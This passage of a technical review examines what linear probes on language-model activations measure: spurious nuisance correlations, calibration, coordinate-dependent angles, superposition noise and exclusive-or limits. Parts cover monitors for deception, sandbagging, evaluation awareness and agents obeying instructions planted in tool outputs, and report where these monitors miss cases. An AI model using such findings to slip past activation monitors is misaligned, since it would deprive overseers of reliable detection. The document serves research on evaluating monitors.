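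An edit that changes the target would spoil the measurement, so Klein had two language models compare each original with its edited version, with the two unlabeled. Klein kept an edit only if both models rated the target as unchanged and the text as still fluent. The nuisance also had to change, and for the product reviews Klein checked this with a word list. This left 41% of the 210 food edits and 93% of the 1,561 gender edits. As a control, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap, so rewording alone explains little of the results below.

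The table shows results for probes trained on data with the 90% match. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Best AUROC, Gemma | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
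| Opinion and negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

With some Qwen probes, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because only nine Qwen probes met the strict test of equivalence and the judges accepted few food edits. The shifts were larger across all the food edits, including those the judges rejected.

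The biographies show most clearly how little can be learned from AUROC about what a probe's score follows. Of the 70 Qwen probes, 65 had AUROCs equivalent to the best one's, yet swapping the person's gender moved the scores of some of these probes more than four times as far as those of others. The correlation between gender and occupation in the training data is also realistic. In the original collection, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so a researcher who simply sampled from it would get much the same training data.

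Across the four settings, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so choosing the more accurate probe sometimes meant choosing the one more sensitive to the nuisance. Testing whether probes responded to the intended concept didn't identify the better ones either, because edits to the remarks about service moved every near-best restaurant probe by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, whether or not it also reacted to food.

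Klein also compared two nuisances, negation and the first person, on the same product reviews. Negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. When Klein gave both nuisances a 90% match with the target in training, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A probe can therefore come to depend on an attribute that is unrelated to the concept outside its training sample.

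In a further test on real, unedited comments, Klein trained toxicity probes on data in which 90% of the toxic comments mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and 90% of the others did not. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on test data with the same pattern. But when the test paired toxic comments that mentioned neither group with harmless comments that mentioned one, the near-best probes scored the harmless comment higher more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.29 to 0.43.

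### Decorrelated training

If the nuisance matches the target in only half of the training examples, it no longer helps to predict the label. On such data, the near-best probes' sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both kinds of product-review edit. For the restaurant reviews, sensitivity fell but didn't always disappear, and it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for the Qwen probes.

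A short calculation for the difference of means explains why some sensitivity can remain. Suppose that an activation is h = Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are directions of length 1 for the target and the nuisance, and c is the cosine between them. If the nuisance matches the target in a proportion ρ of the training examples, N averages ρ among the positives and 1 − ρ among the negatives. The difference of means is then u + kv, with k = 2ρ − 1, and its nuisance sensitivity is

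CF_N = (c + k) / (1 + kc).

| Match in training (ρ) | Cosine between directions (c) | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.96 |

The second row shows the effect of the training data, and the third shows the effect of overlapping directions. Decorrelated training removes only the effect of the training data. In Klein's simulations with similar assumptions, increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity of the standard probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

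In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so their overlap probably affects the scores. Fitted probes can do better than the difference of means because their directions can rotate away from the nuisance direction. After decorrelated training, the logistic probes that Klein selected for accuracy had sensitivities of 0.13 for Qwen and 0.00 for Gemma.

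An average near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions. For the Qwen restaurant probes trained on decorrelated data, the typical net shift was 0.07, but the typical size of the shift in a single review was 0.25. Placebo edits moved the score by only 0.06, although they changed the text less than the food edits did.

### Choosing a better probe and erasing the nuisance

Decorrelated training requires enough examples in which the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. If there are too few to train on, a developer can still use them to choose between probes. Klein's selection rule does this by computing each probe's AUROC only on the development texts in which the two disagree. The rule requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

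Another remedy is to erase the nuisance before fitting the probe. Within each target class, Klein computed the difference between the average activations with and without the nuisance. Klein then removed the component of every activation along these differences and fitted a logistic probe. The table shows the sensitivity of the selected probe after training on data with the 90% match.

| Target, nuisance and model | Selected by ordinary AUROC | Selected on disagreeing texts | Selected on disagreeing texts, with erasure allowed |
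|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service and food, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation and gender, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Opinion and negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion and negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Opinion and first person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

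When erased probes were available, the rule always chose one, which lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. For the toxicity probes, the drop was about 0.035, because mentions of the two groups predicted the label so well in that data. An operator whose traffic had the same pattern as the training data might reasonably keep the more sensitive probe, since it makes fewer errors there. Its lower error rate supports the claim that the score predicts the label, but doesn't show that the score measures toxicity.

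After erasure, the sensitivity in the first row was still 0.34. Erasure removes only an average difference, and editing a particular review can also move the activation in other directions.

### When the label matches the task format

Sometimes a nuisance feature matches the label perfectly, usually because each class comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3 14B for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). They took 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, each set from a different benchmark, and a linear probe identified the kind with 100% accuracy. But the abductive questions had two answer options while the others had four, and the benchmarks differed in topic and wording.

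Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from each activation and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format alone explained the original result.

The test can't support that conclusion, because each benchmark was the only source of one kind of reasoning. If one entry of the activation were 1 for every deductive question and 0 for all others, it would represent deduction perfectly. But subtracting each benchmark's average would make that entry 0 for every question, and a probe's accuracy on it would fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine information. They did not try subtracting only the number of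 options and the response length. When they kept just the two benchmarks with four options, the probe stayed nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The probe's 100% accuracy could therefore come from detecting reasoning, topic or wording.

A better design gives each class more than one format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a language model is processing a test or a real user's request. Earlier studies had contrasted benchmark questions with chat messages. Devbunova added conversational test items and user messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each group as a test.

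| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently followed the layout. Formal language wasn't the reason for its scores, because it did not react to user messages rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark's template. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training texts.

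Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that the probe had learned the difference between testing and real use. Decorrelating the format removed one confound, but the probe could also have learned to recognise the sources, because all the conversational test items came from one dialogue dataset and all the user messages from another. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test.

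### Failure on new datasets

A new dataset often breaks correlations that nobody had thought of. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using one dataset for each class. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two datasets. They then tested the probes on datasets that were not used in training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the harmless training requests came from Alpaca, an instruction dataset.

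| Source of harmful training requests | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Part of this drop may come from the threshold. Each new dataset contains only one class, so these accuracies can't show whether the probe no longer ranked examples correctly or only needed a new threshold.

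Wang and colleagues' other experiments give more direct evidence about what the probes followed. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so vocabulary was enough to separate the classes, though this doesn't show that the probes relied on it. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. Having GPT-4o reword a sample of them, while keeping the content harmless, raised the figure to between 83% and 100%.

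Individual words also affected the probes' verdicts. On harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, 40% to 80% of the verdicts were false alarms. When the team asked the language models directly whether requests were harmful, their answers were correct in 96.5% to 100% of cases, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned some other distinction from their training data.

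Probes for deception have similar weaknesses. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human traits to AI systems, suggests that such probes may instead detect high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a uniform shift in scores can't explain these results.

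The activations did contain the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new datasets using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and these probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.95. They then used labelled examples from the new datasets to search for a small set of directions for each dataset, with 8 to 15 directions on average. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to these directions transferred much better.

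A developer usually has no labels from the data on which a probe will fail. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play texts at both ends of each direction, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, which closed 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

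### Vectors trained on false positives

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect an object that was absent from its training data. They used activations from the image network ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including horses.

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without a horse and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
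3. Train a second probe with these false positives as its "horse" examples.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain a horse.

The team calls the second probe's direction a false-positive concept activation vector. Across all objects, these probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet".

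Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the surroundings, such as grass for horses. Background does not explain all of the 74%, however. The first probe selects the second probe's training images, so some similarity between the two probes is unavoidable, and some false positives may share real features with the object, as a cow does with a horse.

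Changing the background is a cleaner test. When the team replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary classifier probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of difference-of-means probes fell from 80% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. More training data did not make the difference-of-means probes more accurate. The team attributes this to averaging, because a few counterexamples barely change a mean.

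The probes that did best on random backgrounds used the same weights at every position and were trained to respond where the object appears. Their accuracy was 61% on random backgrounds and only 73% on the original images. Since even these probes lost accuracy, part of the drop may occur because the edited images look artificial. For buildings, maps of the score also showed that the probes often relied, unexpectedly, on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky.

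### Checks for a claim to measure a concept

Klein recommends that anyone claiming a direction measures a concept should name the plausible nuisances and test each one. The baseline in the first row below comes from *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of probes that detect whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data.

| Check | Result that supports the claim | What can still go wrong |
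|---|---|---|
| Train the strongest possible classifier on surface differences such as words, length and layout | The probe clearly does better | The probe uses a subtler correlate |
| Compare examples with the same target label | The score doesn't predict the nuisance | The nuisance labels are wrong or too coarse |
| Test examples in which target and nuisance disagree | The probe still ranks the target correctly | The score moves with the nuisance but not far enough to change the order, as with s₂ |
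| Edit only the nuisance | The score moves no more than after a placebo edit of similar size | The edit also changes the target or sounds unnatural |
| Edit only the target | The score moves by about the gap between the classes | The score also follows the nuisance |
| Test a new dataset that contains both classes | The AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold hold up | The new dataset has the same hidden correlation |

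The fourth check depends heavily on the quality of the edits. Klein used two more language models to check 100 of the accepted product-review edits. These models rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as faulty, for example because the opinion had become weaker or stronger.

A probe that passes every check for one nuisance may still depend on another. For example, the results for negation and the first person differed in the same reviews. There is also no general threshold below which a sensitivity is harmless. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* notes that psychologists have no principled threshold for the comparable correlations in their tests. A shift of 0.1 may not matter to an operator who only looks for extreme scores, but it could invalidate a study that compares the average scores of men and women.

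Whether an attribute is a nuisance depends on how the concept is defined. Klein treats negation as separate from a reviewer's opinion, but "not good" can be milder than "bad", and a score that follows the strength of an opinion should differ between the two. The checks can show that a score changes with the wording, but the researcher has to decide whether it should.

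## What does the size of a projection mean?

A probe score of 2.3 has no fixed meaning, because the scale's zero point and unit depend on the training data and the fitting method. If the probe ranks texts well, a text that scores 2.3 is more likely to contain the concept than one that scores 1.1 on the same probe. Interpretations such as "the concept is present", "twice as toxic" or "91% likely" need further evidence.

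### Order, steps and ratios

AUROC can't provide this evidence because it measures only how often a positive example outranks a negative one. Suppose a toxicity probe gives three texts scores of 1, 2 and 4. The third text looks twice as toxic as the second. Adding 10 to every score gives 11, 12 and 14, and the third score is no longer twice the second. Taking base-2 logarithms of the original scores gives 0, 1 and 2, so the gaps between scores, originally 1 and 2, become equal. All three versions put the texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

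A researcher would need texts with independently graded toxicity to show that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in toxicity. To claim that one text is "twice as toxic" as another, the researcher would also need to know what score corresponds to no toxicity. Most probes learn from yes-or-no labels, which contain no information about degree, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a serious but veiled threat.

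### Where the scale comes from

The score can be written as

s = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ + b,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the activation, and θ is the angle between them.

The bias b sets the zero point. In the three-entry example from the first section, a bias of −0.5 put zero halfway between the two training averages. A different set of negative examples would have moved the zero point for the same network. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the concept is absent, and a negative score doesn't mean its opposite is present.

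The length of w sets the scale of the projection. Doubling both w and b turns a score of 2.3 into 4.6 but doesn't change any classifications. With difference of means, the length of w is the distance between the two class averages. With logistic regression, it depends heavily on the penalty. Without a penalty, there is no best length if a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, which is almost always possible when there are fewer examples than activation entries. Lengthening w then keeps pushing the training probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the final length depends on when the optimisation stops.

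Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the activation's distance from the boundary, but this distance still depends on the layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that activations in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so a distance of 2.3 could be large at an early layer and small at a late one. Researchers can instead express a score in standard deviations above the average of a reference collection. The result then depends on the collection, so a text that scores far above average for ordinary traffic may score below average for jailbreaks.

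### When a score is a probability

In logistic regression, the score estimates the natural logarithm of the odds that the label is positive. A score of 2.3 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%, and adding 0.69 to the score doubles the odds. The probe is calibrated at 2.3 if about 91% of the texts with that score are positive. Even a calibrated score indicates only how likely the label is to be positive, not how much of the concept is present.

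Calibration can fail simply because the concept becomes rarer. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data in which half the texts are positive, and an operator uses it on traffic in which 1% are. If the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, the odds that a text scoring 2.3 is positive drop from 10:1 to about 1:10, and the probability drops from 91% to 9%. The AUROC doesn't change. An operator who knows the new rate can correct the scores by subtracting 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, from the bias.

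Changes in wording are harder to correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) uses 500 medical exam questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet language. Logistic probes on four language models learned to recognise right answers from the textbook versions of 400 questions.

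On the remaining textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, was 0.341 across the 16 combinations of model and style. Half the answers in each test set were right, so a useless probe that always gave 50% would have had an error of zero. A probe can therefore rank answers well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The probes had only 800 training texts, compared with 4,096 activation entries in the largest model, so extreme probabilities like those described above probably contributed to the error.

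The team tried two corrections, both fitted on separate labelled examples. Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve to the scores, reduced the average error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few examples. Even after Platt scaling, the error for 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. For one model, the probability cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

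The AUROC fell by 0.21 on questions from another medical exam. Recalibration can't repair this loss because it doesn't reverse the order of any two scores.

Other studies treat calibration as a separate step. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves a set of examples for it and fits a separate conversion for each probe. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that its linear probes' predictions were systematically biased and largely corrected the bias with isotonic regression.

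### Angles depend on coordinates

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine. They take a value near 1 as a sign that the directions represent the same concept and a value near 0 as a sign that the concepts are unrelated. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether language models detect vectors that researchers add to their activations, treats a cosine of 0.97 as alignment and one of −0.09 as near-orthogonality. These values depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations.

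Suppose every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and the later layers compensate so that the output stays the same. A probe keeps all its scores if its weights become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w), because

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

A difference v between two activations, such as a difference of means, becomes Av. The table shows the effect when A = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the second entry by 10.

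| What the vectors are | Before | Cosine before | After | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| Differences between activations | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 0) and (1, 10) | 0.10 |

The two probes now look nearly identical and the two activation differences look nearly unrelated, although no score has changed. Yao and colleagues conclude that probe weights and differences between activations are separate kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers.

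The choice of coordinates also affects the comparison of filters and patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 between the two for LLaMA, but it would be 1 in coordinates where the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

| Quantity | Coordinate changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| A probe's scores, with weights and bias adjusted | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift |
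| Cosine between two directions of the same kind | Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts |
| Length of a difference between activations | Rotation and shifts |

The covariance-weighted cosine from the section on weights also stays the same under any invertible linear map, because it is the correlation between two probes' scores. However, it depends on the texts used to compute it.

Nobody stretches a trained network's activations like this, so a defender of ordinary cosines can argue that the stored coordinates are a fact about the network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that a broader claim requires evidence that the angles are stable across training runs. They also show that the coordinates of some vectors inside attention modules are arbitrary, because a stretch of one set of vectors can cancel a stretch of another. That argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, where most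 probes are used. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a reason to expect informative angles, showing that gradient descent can favour coordinates in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular.

### The causal inner product

A language model's training objective does not determine the coordinate system of its final activations. The next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation and the vectors stored for the tokens. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and the token vectors by A⁻ᵀ leaves all these products the same.

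In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed measuring angles so that two concepts should be perpendicular if each can change without the other. Language and gender meet this condition, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian don't, because a word can't undergo both.

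To find a suitable measure, the team assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such concept carries no information about the other. Learning that the word is French, for example, shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to replace the ordinary dot product of two token-vector directions x and y with

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

which they call a causal inner product. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors γ, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. The same result comes from first whitening the token vectors, which gives them equal variance in all directions and no correlations, and then taking an ordinary dot product, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains.

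The causal cosine solves the problem in the table above. If the token vectors start with a variance of 1 in each entry and no correlation between entries, the causal cosine of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. It is still 0.71 after the change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, estimating a direction for each from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as changes from one language to another, often were not. The French-to-Spanish direction separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male-to-female direction did not.

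The method's assumptions leave d numbers undetermined, and the team set them to 1 without a principled reason. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, so it can't be used for truthfulness. The method also applies only to the last layer.

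Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. When they applied it to Gemma 2B, they found that words for joy were spread around zero along the direction for sadness, although they had expected opposites to have negative values. Invented categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also came out nearly perpendicular, as did concepts in an untrained model with random token vectors.

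Random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a measure captures independence of meaning. The non-zero values for related concepts in LLaMA-2 are better evidence, since random directions wouldn't produce them. But the result for joy and sadness suggests that whitening can also hide important relations.

### How much do other features add?

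Under superposition, feature directions are not all orthogonal, so a projection onto one feature's direction also includes contributions from other features. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose 100 other features are active, each with strength 1. Each adds its cosine with the probe's direction to the projection. If these cosines are independent, the variance of their sum is 100/4,096, so its standard deviation is 10/64, or about 0.16. In general, k active features of strength 1 in d dimensions add noise of about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude. The target feature adds 1 when its strength is 1, so the projection then usually falls between 0.84 and 1.16.

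Li and colleagues also derived the exact distribution for directions with random, normally distributed entries. When a feature is absent, its projection varies around zero with a standard deviation of ‖h‖/√d. The noise therefore grows with the length of the activation. A single unrelated feature of strength 10 adds as much noise as 100 unrelated features of strength 1.

Noise of 0.16 hardly affects the ranking, with an AUROC above 0.9999, but it can matter for an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, a text without the feature sets off a false alarm about 0.07% of the time. If only one text in 1,000 contains the feature, about four in ten alarms are false.

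These figures assume that the probe's weights lie exactly along the feature's direction. A trained probe can do better if its weights point away from features that often interfere, but overlap still limits what any linear readout can recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which a network stores two rare features in one dimension, and every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

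The calculation also assumes that the overlaps are unrelated to meaning. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts, where many words tend to occur together. The networks arranged related words in clusters and cycles. The team concluded that the usual account, which treats interference as noise to be minimised, is incomplete for realistic data.

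Related features can then shift a score much further. If ten active features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the probe's direction, they add 1.0 to the projection, as much as the target itself. Ten features with random directions would typically add or subtract only 0.05. A probe for "doctor" could give a high score to a text about wards, nurses and surgery that mentions no doctor. In some of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), correlated features merged into a single direction, and a projection can't separate features that share one.

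### From ranking to an alarm

An alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't indicate where to set it or how well it will work. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation-based monitors in four settings. One was McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark of high-stakes conversations. In the others, the monitors predicted whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. Gao set each threshold on separate harmless examples, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% or 10% of harmless cases.

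| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms | 5% limit: cases caught | 10% limit: false alarms | 10% limit: cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, probe and text features | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, probe and text features | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions, last-token probe | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
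| Planted instructions, average-activation probe | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Browser tasks, last-token probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

At the 5% limit, the average-activation probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. Its AUROC of 0.922 covers all possible thresholds, but only the few highest meet the limit. The AUROC also compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task.

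The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless task with ten attempts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of triggering at least one. A reviewer who has to investigate every task with an alarm would therefore have to investigate about 40% of such tasks.

The last-token probe's threshold was meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. Gao calculated that a rate at least this high would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test and calibration cases came from the same distribution, so the scores had probably shifted between the two sets.

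The browser tasks had too few harmless examples to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among m harmless examples, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it can be as high as 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. Raising the limit to 10% of future harmless cases still requires 29 examples, and Gao had 23. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so the audit doesn't count its lack of false alarms as a success.

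The audit did find that the probe helped with high-stakes conversations, where adding it to the text features raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. The results on planted instructions come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack, with two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can also lead to a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well specifically where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.918 instead of 0.934, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A separate version aimed at the 5% limit caught only 57.4% of refusals instead of 71.9%.

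## Can a concept be present when a linear probe does not find it?

A linear probe can miss a concept that the activation determines exactly, because the probe can use only one weighted sum of the activation's values. A failed probe shows only that one fitting method, given one set of labelled examples, found no useful direction at one layer and token position. If the probe has several thousand weights and was trained on a few hundred examples, it may have failed because it had too little data. A low score on a single text from a probe that normally works is even weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the text may express the concept in a way that the training examples did not.

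A linear method can also read a value more easily at some tokens than at others. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a language model evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step. At each stage, they measured how few random directions were needed to separate the activations by the value of one sub-expression. Separation was easiest just before the model wrote that value, and it became easier again, though less so, when a later step required it. In between, separability fell back to its starting level, although trained linear probes still read the value accurately.

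### The exclusive-or

Suppose each activation has two entries, each +1 or −1, and an example is positive when the product of its entries is positive. With the two classes swapped, this is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

| h₁ | h₂ | Class | h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Positive | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Positive | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Negative | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Negative | −1 |

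Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives every text the same score. No other choice of weights can classify all four examples correctly either. The two positive examples require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two negative examples require b < 0 by the same argument, so no probe can satisfy all four conditions. The best linear probe classifies three of the four examples correctly, and any weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product h₁h₂ determines the class. If an earlier layer had written that product into a third entry, a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would classify all four correctly.

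A linear probe can miss a concept because of how researchers happened to label the data. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, then probed it for whether each square was empty, black or white. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes had high error rates, while small neural networks reached error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes succeeded once Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move. If +1 or −1 encodes whether a piece belongs to that player, and another +1 or −1 encodes whether Black is about to move, the piece's colour is the product of the two. Recovering colour from these two values therefore requires an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute.

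A linear probe can sometimes read the exclusive-or of two properties from a language model's activations, even when the model has no obvious use for it. Samuel Marks found this in 2024 for arbitrary pairs of properties, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". In the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter proposed that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. If the directions for two properties only add, the four possible activations form a flat parallelogram, and no linear boundary separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A small interaction lifts one corner out of the plane, which makes a linear boundary possible but leaves little margin for noise. Another commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got probe accuracy above 90% on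 each property but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether either property is present.

A linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights may favour a single feature over the exclusive-or of two features, even when both are linearly readable, because the exclusive-or can require larger weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a small network in which reading one input feature took weights of at most 4, while reading the exclusive-or of two features took weights of up to 13.3.

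### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have more than two values and need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. Engels and colleagues clustered the directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They found few other interpretable examples and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

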